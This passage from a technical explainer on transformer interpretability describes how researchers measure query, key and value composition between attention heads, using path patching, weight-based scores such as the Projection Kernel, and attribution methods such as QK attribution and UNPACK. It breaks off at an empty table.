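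These percentages are hard to interpret as the amount of information each route carries. A model with information about the two names but not about which one was repeated could choose between them at random and be right about half the time. In the same paper, a model with only one head did roughly this, giving each name a probability of about 0.5. Being wrong on every sequence is worse than chance, which suggests that subtraction did more than remove information. The model had trained on all 60 possible sequences, and subtraction probably gave the second head an input unlike any it received in training. Replacing the first head's output with its output on another sequence would be a better test of what each route carries.

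Unlike that model, most language models use layer normalization, so removing a writer also rescales everything else the reader receives. If the writer supplies a quarter of the residual vector's variance and its output is uncorrelated with the rest, removing it scales everything else up by about 15%.

Path patching can also change the normalization scale, because Wang and colleagues recalculate the normalization after replacing the earlier head's output. However, a replacement from a similar sentence usually has a similar size, so it should disturb the scale less than removing the output does. A researcher can also keep the normalization divisor at its original value and compare the results.

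### Swapping queries and keys in large models

A researcher can replace a later head's entire query or key, rather than just one earlier component's contribution to it. This shows what information the query or key carries, regardless of which earlier components supplied it.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested the query input of attention heads in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt listed several items and asked for one of a certain kind, such as the fruit or the vehicle. Some heads attended from the end of the prompt to the matching item. The researchers saved the query of one of these heads from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted it into a prompt that listed other items and asked for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

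Changing one head often did not change the answer, because other heads counteracted the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to select heads that changed the answer together, and found 79. Changing the queries of all 79 made the model favour the fruit over the other items in 86.3% of cases. When the first prompt had asked for a fruit but listed none, the model still did so in 80% of cases, so the queries carried the criterion and not just a particular answer.

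To test the keys, the researchers kept the new queries and swapped the fruit's keys with those of an unrelated item. Attention moved to the unrelated item, and the model chose it in 78.3% of cases. The values stayed in place, so the heads were copying from a different item.

What the heads copied was harder to establish. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from another prompt that listed the same items in a different order. This raised the logits of both the other prompt's answer and the item in the original prompt that held the same position as that answer did in the other prompt. The heads may write both the item and its position. However, they are spread over several layers, so the earlier heads could also have passed the criterion to the queries of the later ones. Replacing the outputs of connected heads all at once can't distinguish these possibilities.

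The route also depended on whether the question came before or after the list. When the question came first, swapping queries between prompts had almost no effect. The model seemed to mark each matching item as it processed the list, then search for the marks. Replacing the items' residual vectors with vectors from neutral text lowered accuracy to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last. Because this test replaced the whole residual vectors, it doesn't show whether later heads read the mark through their keys or their values.

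Carefully chosen prompts can help separate attention from content even when a researcher changes the whole residual vector. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-70B on short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. A second story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so the answer is now "tea", the first drink mentioned.

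The researchers copied the residual vector at the end of the second prompt into the first. The result depends on what the vector contains at that layer:

| Contents of the copied vector | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Coffee |
| An instruction to look at the first drink | Beer |
| The second story's answer | Tea |

Between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which was wrong for both stories. After layer 56, it became "tea". Prakash and colleagues concluded that the vector first holds a pointer, which enters the query and matches an address in the key at the right drink. Between layers 52 and 56, attention retrieves the drink itself through the value. They call this process a lookback. The test measures answers rather than attention weights, so it gives only indirect evidence about the query and value. But the answer "beer" would be hard to explain if the vector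 already contained "tea".

A related test gave evidence that queries and keys interact. Prakash and colleagues took a story stating that one character could not see what another did, and inserted residual vectors from a version in which the character could. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the vectors only at the sentence about visibility had no effect, nor did replacing them only at the question and answer tokens. Replacing both sets gave the answer expected if the character could see. The researchers explain that an address from one version doesn't match a pointer from the other, so both must be replaced together.

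In current models, several heads often share the same keys and values, so changing a key to test one head also changes the attention of the others. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies vision-language models in which four heads share each set of keys. To test one head at a time, it recalculates that head's attention scores to the image with keys from another prompt and keeps the other three heads' original scores. In its value patch, the head keeps its own attention weights and applies them to values from the other prompt.

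A researcher can also change a key and value for only some of the positions that use them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer that produces two-digit answers, and replaced the key and value at one input position only for the positions that produce the answer. All other positions still used the originals. This isolates a connection between two positions, but it doesn't show whether the key or the value carried the information, because both were replaced together. To separate them, a researcher can replace only the key in one run and only the value in another.

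## 2021 to 2026: Estimating composition from the weights

Path patching tests a few connections at a time, on prompts the researcher has to choose. A score computed from the weights needs no prompts, so a researcher can calculate it for every pair of heads in a model and use the results to decide which connections to test. Elhage and colleagues proposed the first such score in 2021. In GPT-2 Small, it was a poor guide to connections already confirmed, and researchers have since tried to fix it.

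### The 2021 composition score

The score multiplies a matrix of the reader by a matrix of the writer and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors:

score = ‖W_reader W_writer‖ / (‖W_reader‖ ‖W_writer‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. W_writer is always the writer's W_OV, and W_reader depends on the route:

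| Route | W_reader | Product written out |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_QK transposed | W_Kᵀ W_Q · W_O W_V |
| K-composition | W_QK | W_Qᵀ W_K · W_O W_V |
| V-composition | the reader's W_OV | W_O W_V · W_O W_V |

In each row, the factors before the dot belong to the reader and those after it to the writer. The transpose in the first row puts the reader's W_Q next to the writer's W_O, so the product measures what the query reads from the writer's output.

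Suppose the residual stream has two entries and both heads have d_head = 1. The writer reads the first entry and writes it to the second, so it writes along (0, 1). The reader's query weights are (1, 0), its key weights (0.6, 0.8) and its value weights (0.8, −0.6), and it writes to the first entry. With a semicolon between rows, the K-composition product is

W_QK W_OV = [0.6 0.8; 0 0] [0 0; 1 0] = [0.8 0; 0 0]

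Both factors have norm 1 and the product has norm 0.8, so the score is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0 for query composition and 0.6 for value composition. When d_head is 1, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writer's output direction and the reader's input direction.

The K-composition score ignores sign, so a large score doesn't show whether the later head attends more or less to a matching token. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to find out. They had first noticed the induction heads because of their large scores, but they pointed out that the eigenvalue check wasn't circular, since a large score could just as easily have come with negative eigenvalues as with positive ones.

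A score also has to be compared with the score expected by chance. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, so the value score of 0.6 in the example is slightly below chance. In more dimensions, random directions are closer to perpendicular. For randomly oriented heads, the squared score averages 1/d_model, so a typical score in GPT-2 Small is about 1/√768, or 0.036.

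Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes from each head pair's score. Most pairs of trained heads scored much lower than the random matrices, which suggests that most earlier heads write their output to directions where a given later head has little weight.

### The error in the 2021 diagram

When Elhage and colleagues first plotted these scores for their two-layer model, the only composition seemed to be between one first-layer head and the keys of some second-layer heads. They concluded that the model had no significant Q- or V-composition. They later found that a library they had written to speed up low-rank matrix calculations had computed the wrong quantity.

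The K-composition product W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V is a d_model × d_model matrix. Moving its first factor to the end gives W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ, which is only d_head × d_head. The smaller matrix has the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues, so it is a useful shortcut for calculating them. The library also used this shortcut for the Frobenius norm, which the move doesn't preserve. A valid shortcut for the norm is to write its square as the trace of the original matrix times its own transpose, then rearrange the factors inside that trace.

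The rearranged product contains W_V W_Qᵀ, which compares what the writer's value reads with what the reader's query reads. In the two-entry example both read the first entry, so the wrong formula happens to give the correct score of 0.8. If the query reads the second entry instead, the correct score is still 0.8 because the key still picks up the writer's output, but the wrong formula gives 0.

An induction head passes this extra test because its query and the previous-token head's value both read a token's identity. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

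For V-composition, the same rearrangement puts the writer's W_V next to the reader's W_O. The result is large only if the reader writes in directions that the writer reads from, which is unrelated to whether the reader reads the writer's output. The lack of V-composition in the first diagram was therefore not evidence that the heads lacked it. The frozen-attention experiment is better evidence that V-composition mattered little in that model.

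In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head was as important as before. The main addition was that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, as induction heads in some other models do.

### Strong and weak directions

Even when calculated correctly, the score mixes up how well two heads' directions line up with how evenly each head spreads its strength over its directions. The singular value decomposition separates the two. It writes a matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction, multiplies by a strength called a singular value, and writes another direction. A head's W_OV in GPT-2 Small has 64 components. If the reader's components have strengths σ_i and read directions v_i, and the writer's have strengths τ_j and write directions u_j, then

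score² = Σ_ij σ_i² τ_j² (v_i · u_j)² / (Σ_i σ_i² · Σ_j τ_j²)

Suppose a later head reads exactly the 64 directions that an earlier head writes, all with equal strength. The score is only 1/√64, or 0.125, even though the match is perfect. If each head instead had one dominant direction and the two aligned, the score would be close to 1.

Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a different denominator, the largest norm the product could have for the two heads' singular values. To find it, one sorts each head's singular values from largest to smallest, multiplies the two lists in pairs, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. Both of these matches then score 1. But strong components still count for more than weak ones, and heads don't necessarily communicate through their strongest components.

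Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied this in GPT-2 Small, using heads from the indirect-object circuit that were already known to interact. The original scores of these heads were not reliably higher than those of random heads. The researchers then scored each component of a head separately. A component's strength cancels between the numerator and denominator of its score, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one.

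They tried this on one kind of connection for each route:

| Route | Writer and reader | Components that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | S-Inhibition head L8H6 to Name Mover L9H9 | One, five standard deviations above the head's average |
| Value | Duplicate-token head L3H0 to the S-Inhibition heads | Two |
| Key | Previous-token head L4H11 to induction head L5H5 | None |

The difference is plausibly due to how much information each head passes on. An S-Inhibition head mainly has to convey which of two names to avoid, which a single direction can do, whereas a previous-token head has to convey which of thousands of tokens came before, which takes many directions. If so, the difference comes from what these particular heads do and not from the routes themselves.

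Merullo and colleagues checked the query result by editing the weights. They removed one component at a time from an S-Inhibition head and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring component generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though removing it from L7H3 had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each S-Inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. Weaker components therefore carried the signal, which helps explain why the score for whole matrices did not detect it.

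The same method made many of the circuit's other heads stand out without running the model, but the researchers already knew which component of L7H9 to start from. When they looked for new connections to L9H9's queries, L8H3 scored highly. This head tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next, for example from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork". Removing its top component changed the attention difference on the indirect-object task by less than 0.01. In ordinary web text, adding a multiple of that component's output direction to the residual stream shifted L9H9's attention slightly on average, but inconsistently across examples.

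### Scores during training

The original score has been more useful in small attention-only models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked K-composition scores over the training of a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages using an estimate of how many ways the weights could change without affecting the loss.

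| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and the future previous-token and induction heads began to compose |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads developed induction patterns, and in-context learning improved |

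The weights of these heads had started to align before the induction patterns appeared. Hoogland and colleagues concluded that the circuit begins to form during training before attention patterns or outputs measurably change. However, some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token in the second stage, so it is clearer that weights changed before attention patterns in the induction heads than in the heads that feed them.

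The researchers had used composition scores to identify the circuit's first-layer heads, so it isn't surprising that those heads ended up with high scores. The new information is when the scores rose. That timing can't be an effect of the input text, because the scores depend only on the weights.

### The Projection Kernel

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) removed the strengths from the score altogether. The Projection Kernel measures how much the subspace of the residual stream that a writer can write to overlaps with the subspace that a reader's query, key or value input can read. The 64 columns of the writer's W_O span the first subspace, and the 64 rows of the reader's W_Q, W_K or W_V span the second.

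It does this with principal angles. The first, θ_1, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already used, and so on up to the 64th. The kernel is then

PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_64

If the subspaces share ten perpendicular directions and are otherwise at right angles, the kernel is 10. If they are identical, it is 64, regardless of the singular values. In the two-entry example, the kernel is 0 for the query, 0.64 for the key and 0.36 for the value.

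For random subspaces of the size found in GPT-2 Small, the kernel averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Its values vary more for trained weights, even for pairings that can't carry composition, such as an earlier head's value weights with a later head's output weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution when using the random distribution for significance tests. The distributions for output-to-query, output-to-key and output-to-value pairs were much further from random.

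The kernel and the 2021 score ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three routes. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations were −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. The measures therefore differ most on the high-scoring pairs that a researcher would choose to investigate.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared how useful the measures were by testing whether high-scoring pairs contained heads with known functions. They used the labels from the indirect-object circuit, with some changes to the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, and labelled 36 of the 144 heads. They ranked the pairs by each measure and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected heads that have labels, and recall is the share of labelled heads that are selected. The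 maximum area is 1, and a random ranking should get roughly 0.25 because a quarter of the heads have labels.

| Measure | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| 2021 composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| 2021 formula applied to W_O and one input matrix | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

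The last two are general measures of similarity between matrices. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the relationships among the rows of one matrix with those among the rows of the other, and Procrustes similarity measures how closely one matrix fits the other after the rotation that best aligns them.

The kernel clearly improved on the 2021 score for queries and keys. For queries and values, the 2021 score did no better than a random ranking, which agrees with Merullo and colleagues' findings. For values, the kernel was only slightly better than random, and three of the other measures did better.

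Only one of the kernel's 20 highest-scoring output-to-value connections was between two labelled heads, from L10H0 to L11H3. Interventions had confirmed connections from duplicate-token heads to the values of S-Inhibition heads, but none of these were in the top 20. If these heads communicate through only one or two directions, as Merullo and colleagues found for L3H0, a measure that counts all 64 directions equally could easily miss the connection. Those one or two directions can add at most 1 or 2 to a kernel that is already about 5.3 by chance.

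Many earlier heads instead had high value-composition scores with L4H7. This head often attends from a token to itself, with an average weight of 0.36 on repeated random tokens. It then passes on information that later heads at that position could also read directly from the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate these two routes.

No measure was consistently best for values in other models. In BLOOM-560M, the kernel scored 0.164 and linear CKA scored 0.193. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the 2021 score was highest at 0.156, and the kernel scored 0.137. The kernel still had the highest average over the three routes in both models.

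All of these numbers show how well a measure finds labelled heads, not whether it finds the right connections between them. A measure could score well on values by pairing labelled heads that don't compose through values, so the results for linear CKA and Procrustes similarity don't show that those measures detect V-composition. The test also counts unlabelled heads as mistakes, though they may have important functions outside the indirect-object task.

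### What the weights leave out

A score from the weights shows that a reader could use a writer's output, but whether it does on a given input depends on what the residual stream contains and where both heads attend. In the two-entry example, the K-composition score is 0.8. Consider three possible inputs:

- If the first entry is 0 at every position, the writer has nothing to copy and the reader's keys don't change.
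- If the first entry is 1 at every position, the writer adds (0, 1) everywhere. All the reader's keys change by the same amount, and softmax cancels the effect.
- If the first entry is 1 at only one position, the effect depends on which positions the writer attends to from each source.

The V-composition score has the same problem, and V-composition also requires the reading head to attend to the positions where the writing head wrote something useful. Improving the score can't solve this, because the attention patterns don't exist until the model processes a text. For example, Yamagiwa and colleagues note that a diagram of overlapping subspaces can't show that the S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers' queries at the last token.

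The 2021 score also weights all input directions equally, because the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the average squared length of its output over inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. Real residual vectors are concentrated in some directions, so a component that looks strong in the weights may rarely receive much input. The Projection Kernel also counts every direction equally, so it doesn't correct for this.

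Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that the 2021 score can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a model has no layer normalization, and we multiply everything written to the first entry of the residual stream by 10 and divide the weights that read that entry by 10. The model's outputs stay the same. In the two-entry example, the key weights become (0.06, 0.8), and the K-composition score rises from 0.8 to 0.997. But the kernel also changes, from 0.64 to 0.994, because stretching the stream changes the angles between directions. Only rotations of the stream leave the kernel unchanged.

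### Rotary embedding and shared keys and values

Merullo and colleagues considered rotary embedding, which newer architectures use, an obstacle to computing Q- and K-composition scores because it makes W_QK depend on the distance between tokens. They suggested using W_Q and W_K separately but didn't try it. The Projection Kernel uses them separately. Rotary embedding rotates a query after W_Q has produced it, so it doesn't change which directions of the residual stream the query can read. Rotary embedding doesn't complicate V-composition scores.

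Many current models also share keys and values between heads to make inference faster. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but use the same W_K and W_V. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share them. Every reader in such a group therefore has the same Projection Kernel with a given writer for keys, and likewise for values. Yamagiwa and colleagues left out Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which uses grouped-query attention, when they looked for heads with unusually many strong connections, because it had so many tied values.

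The ties correctly reflect that the heads in a group receive identical keys and values, but the same change in a key can affect their attention patterns differently. Suppose two heads share keys with two entries, and a writer can change only the first entry. If one head's queries use mainly the first entry and the other's use mainly the second, only the first head's attention will change much. The kernel is the same for both heads because it leaves out the reader's W_Q. The 2021 K-composition score includes W_Q through W_QK, so it would be high for the first head and close to zero for the second.

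## Attribution with attention held fixed, and its extension to explain attention

Attribution methods, unlike scores computed from the weights, run the model on a prompt and divide its output among everything that contributed to it. This is simplest when the contributions add up, so Anthropic's March 2025 attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021. These graphs trace the content that heads copy but can't explain why a head attended where it did. Later methods also attribute attention scores, and some follow queries, keys and values separately.

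### What the edges of an attribution graph measure

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built their graphs from features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often matches something a person can name, such as "the previous word was a title". To find features, they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from a small number of active features. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible output tokens and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

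An edge measures how much one node adds to another. With attention patterns and normalization factors frozen, everything between two features is linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a single head carries the influence from position j to position i, the edge is

edge = a_s · A_ij · e_tᵀ W_OV d_s

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, d_s is the direction it writes to, and e_t is the direction the target feature reads. When several heads in a row carry the influence, the product contains each head's attention weight and OV matrix, so the edges include value composition.

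Query and key composition affect an edge only through the attention weight A_ij, which the graph treats as a constant. Suppose a "Sally" feature has activation 2, and a head's OV matrix turns each unit of it into 1.5 units of input to a "say Sally" feature. The head can attend to seven positions, and its score is 4 for the "Sally" position and 0 for the rest, so the "Sally" position gets a weight of 0.90. The edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" is 2 × 0.90 × 1.5 = 2.70. Now suppose another feature at the same position, "the previous token was Aunt", supplied the entire score of 4 through the key. If the head's W_V doesn't read this feature, the feature's own edge is zero, even though without the feature the weight would be 0.14 and the "Sally" edge would be 0.43.

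Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph had strong edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" output, but didn't show that the heads attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph connected the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but didn't show how the model selected that option. The researchers wrote that this limitation made many of their graphs essentially useless, although they worked well where attention wasn't the important step.

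In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added features for the outputs of attention layers. They found that this showed in which layer and at which position attention acted, but not how the attention patterns formed.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs with QK attribution. They trained sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few features, on the residual stream at every layer. The residual vector at each position then becomes a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. Substituting these sums into the formula for the attention score gives

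√d_head · s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) d_aᵀ W_QK d_b + terms with a bias or an error

where f_a(i) is the activation of feature a at the reading position and f_b(j) that of feature b at the source. Each term belongs to one query feature and one key feature, and the researcher lists the terms by size.

This is the same algebra as the four-term expansion for a writer and a reader, but with features instead of heads. A feature doesn't identify the component that wrote it, so to establish Q- or K-composition between two heads, the researcher has to follow the graph's edges back from the query or key feature to the head that wrote it.

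Listing feature pairs is more informative than listing the important features on each side. In a version of the prompt with an aunt called Mary Sue, a feature for the current token "Mary" in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the query matched the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak, so the score combined at least two independent matches.

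The query bias also interacted with general name features in the key, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) isolates such tendencies by splitting each query and each key into an average part and a part specific to the position. The product of the average query and the specific key shows which tokens a head tends to attend to from every position. Splitting the specific parts into features gave fairly few sizable interactions.

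### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher also needs to know which heads' scores to expand. For each edge between features in adjacent layers, Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading:

loading of head h = a_s a_t · A^h_ij · d_tᵀ W^h_OV d_s

The loading is large only if the head attends to the source and its OV matrix turns the source feature into the target feature. An attention weight of 0.9 and an OV term of 0.5 give 0.45 before the two activations are multiplied in, while a weight of 0.1 and an OV term of 2 give 0.20. The edge is the sum of the head loadings in that layer, plus what passes through the MLP layer and what stays in the residual stream.

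This calculation isn't practical for the original graphs, whose edges can span many layers. At each layer in between, the influence can pass through any head or skip the heads. With 12 heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible routes. With features at every layer, each edge passes through at most one head. A chain of two heads becomes two edges with a feature between them, so value composition appears as separate steps rather than within a single edge.

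However, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for small changes around the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the alternatives they tried, including features for attention outputs, accumulated more error from layer to layer.

### Induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find the heads that copy "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Using QK attribution, they found that these heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles.

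To test this, they chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They then scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in these heads' keys. The values still contained everything needed to copy "Sally". Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, which is strong evidence that the features acted through the keys.

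The researchers had to change many heads, and they suspected that later heads compensated by attending to "Sally" themselves. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

The features reached "Sally" through a group of earlier heads, which turned "Aunt" features into features for "the last token was Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" ran through these heads. Their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features in the query matching "title before a name" features in the key. This is induction through K-composition, but the first step depends on the kind of word as well as its position. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, although it must matter when a text contains several titles and names. They reported an intervention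 only for the later heads.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an induction head in Haiku that matches sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest QK term pairs an "ea" sound in the query with a line break after an "ee" sound in the key. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would copy a token, so it differs from an ordinary one only in its queries and keys.

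The researchers also traced K-composition that could not have been guessed from the tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a", mainly because of a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. These replacements tested how the later head's attention depends on the query. The evidence for the earlier head's role comes from its attention and its OV circuit rather than from removing it.

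### Checking that a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

In both cases, the answer depended on edges from features at "banana" to the position of the color. For "yellow", these edges led to a feature for plausible properties, and for "red", to a feature for discordant statements. The source features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results. The important difference was which heads carried the edges:

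| Heads | Effect of yellow in the query and banana in the key | Effect of red in the query and banana in the key | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Plausible property |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score | Discordant statement |

The researchers tested this by changing only the queries of these heads. In the "yellow" prompt, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" using concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" using discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement,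 whereas one discordance head is enough to reject it.

The same heads responded similarly to sums. When the model was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the query at "23" used a feature for numbers five apart. This feature matched "5" in the key. Replacing "5" with "6" reversed the signs of the contributions.

Another case was a French prompt meaning "the opposite of small is", which Haiku completes with the word for "big". Weakening "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made the model predict "petit" (small) and its synonyms instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied a similar prompt in a model trained to use fewer attention connections. Five query-key pairs carried 80% of the attribution from "large" to "small". The paper describes its results as agreeing with those of Kamath and colleagues, but in its model the "opposite" features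 mainly affected the keys, so the same information can evidently enter through the queries in one model and the keys in another.

### From scores to attention weights

QK attribution explains attention scores but not how sources compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues could look up the terms, including negative ones, for every other source, but they had no automatic way to find the terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Luger and colleagues noted in May 2026 that they still studied one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B".

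Error terms are the other main limitation. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features in its keys. But they couldn't fully trace how the model computes those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

One way to include competition is to differentiate the head's output through softmax. Let V_j be the value at source j, projected onto a direction of interest, and let F_i = Σ_j A_ij V_j be the head's output in that direction. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), a study of vision models published in July, uses the derivative

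∂F_i / ∂s_ij = A_ij (V_j − F_i)

Raising a score increases the output only if the value at that source is above the weighted average. In the opening example, "The dogs bark", the weights at "bark" are (0.11, 0.79, 0.11) and the values are (0, 1, 0). The derivatives of the output with respect to the scores are −0.08, 0.17 and −0.08. They sum to zero, so raising all three scores equally has no effect, as expected with softmax. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the same derivative to carry attribution back into the queries and keys. Like any gradient, this derivative can be misleadingly small when softmax is saturated.

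Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reduce this problem by recalculating the attention weights. Their method, ACC++, starts with one head and one pair of positions:

1. Split the residual vector at the reading position into the outputs of earlier components, and each output into its parts along the singular directions of W_QK.
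2. Estimate how much each part contributes to the attention weight after softmax, using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a range of inputs.
3. Remove the part with the largest contribution, recompute the weight, and repeat until it falls below a threshold.
4. Do the same on the key side, where removing a part can also change the keys of competing sources.

Applying these steps to each component found this way produces a graph. On the indirect-object task, the graphs for GPT-2 Small averaged 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version that used a linear approximation instead of softmax. For Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. The new version also defines the parts more narrowly, so softmax can't account for the whole reduction.

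ACC++ traces the causes of attention, so all its edges into a head go to the query or the key. A writer that affects only what the reader copies therefore has no edge to that reader. A graph with frozen attention has the opposite gap, because it leaves out effects on the query and key.

### Following all three inputs with UNPACK

Chen and colleagues follow all three inputs at once with UNPACK, a method that needs one forward pass and no gradients, interventions or extra training. It works backward from a logit:

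1. Measure how much each component's output adds to the logit. This is the component's credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attended to, according to how much each supplied to the output.
3. Split each position's credit equally between a query, a key and a value branch. Within each branch, divide it among earlier components according to how much they contributed to the score through the query, to the score through the key, or to the value.
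4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

A researcher can also start from a head instead of a logit to rank that head's inputs. Chen and colleagues did this on 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, where path patching had already established several connections. They left first-layer heads out of the ranking:

| Receiving heads and branch | Writers | Median rank | How often the writers appeared |
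|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers, query | S-Inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| Name Movers, key | S-Inhibition heads | 10 | 48% |
| S-Inhibition heads, value | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-Inhibition heads, value | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads, key | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

UNPACK thus recovered the known connections and the input each one uses, including the value connections, which had been hard to detect from the weights.

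The equal split between branches is a choice that doesn't follow from the model's computation. It doesn't affect these rankings, which compare writers within one branch, but it affects comparisons between branches and the credit of longer paths. For example, a head at the first position of a text can attend only to that position, so changing its query or key has no effect on its output. UNPACK would still assign two thirds of the head's credit to the query and key branches. Chen and colleagues report sensitivity tests for other settings, but not for the branch weights.

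Credit through the key can also mislead because UNPACK divides each source's score separately. A component that adds the same amount to every score gets credit, even though softmax cancels the change. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a separate interaction score, the standard deviation of a component's key-side contributions across the sources. A component that adds 2 to only one of three scores gets an interaction score of 0.94, while one that adds 2 to all three gets 0.

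They compared interaction scores with ablation in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each selected component, they subtracted its output from the input of every later attention layer and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and this drop in performance averaged between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model. A similar test for MLP layers gave 0.86 to 0.96. These results support using the scores to judge which components matter, but not to separate the three kinds of composition, because the attention score covers only keys and the ablation removed the component from queries, keys and values together.

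### When contribution and causal effect differ

UNPACK measures what a component contributed to the computation that took place. This may differ from the effect of removing the component, because the model might have produced the same answer without it.

To find contributions specific to the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues compared the original prompts with prompts containing three different names, where no name repeats. The table shows each head's average share of the credit entering the S-Inhibition heads, with all three branches combined:

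| Writer | Prompts with a repeated name | Prompts with three different names |
|---|---|---|
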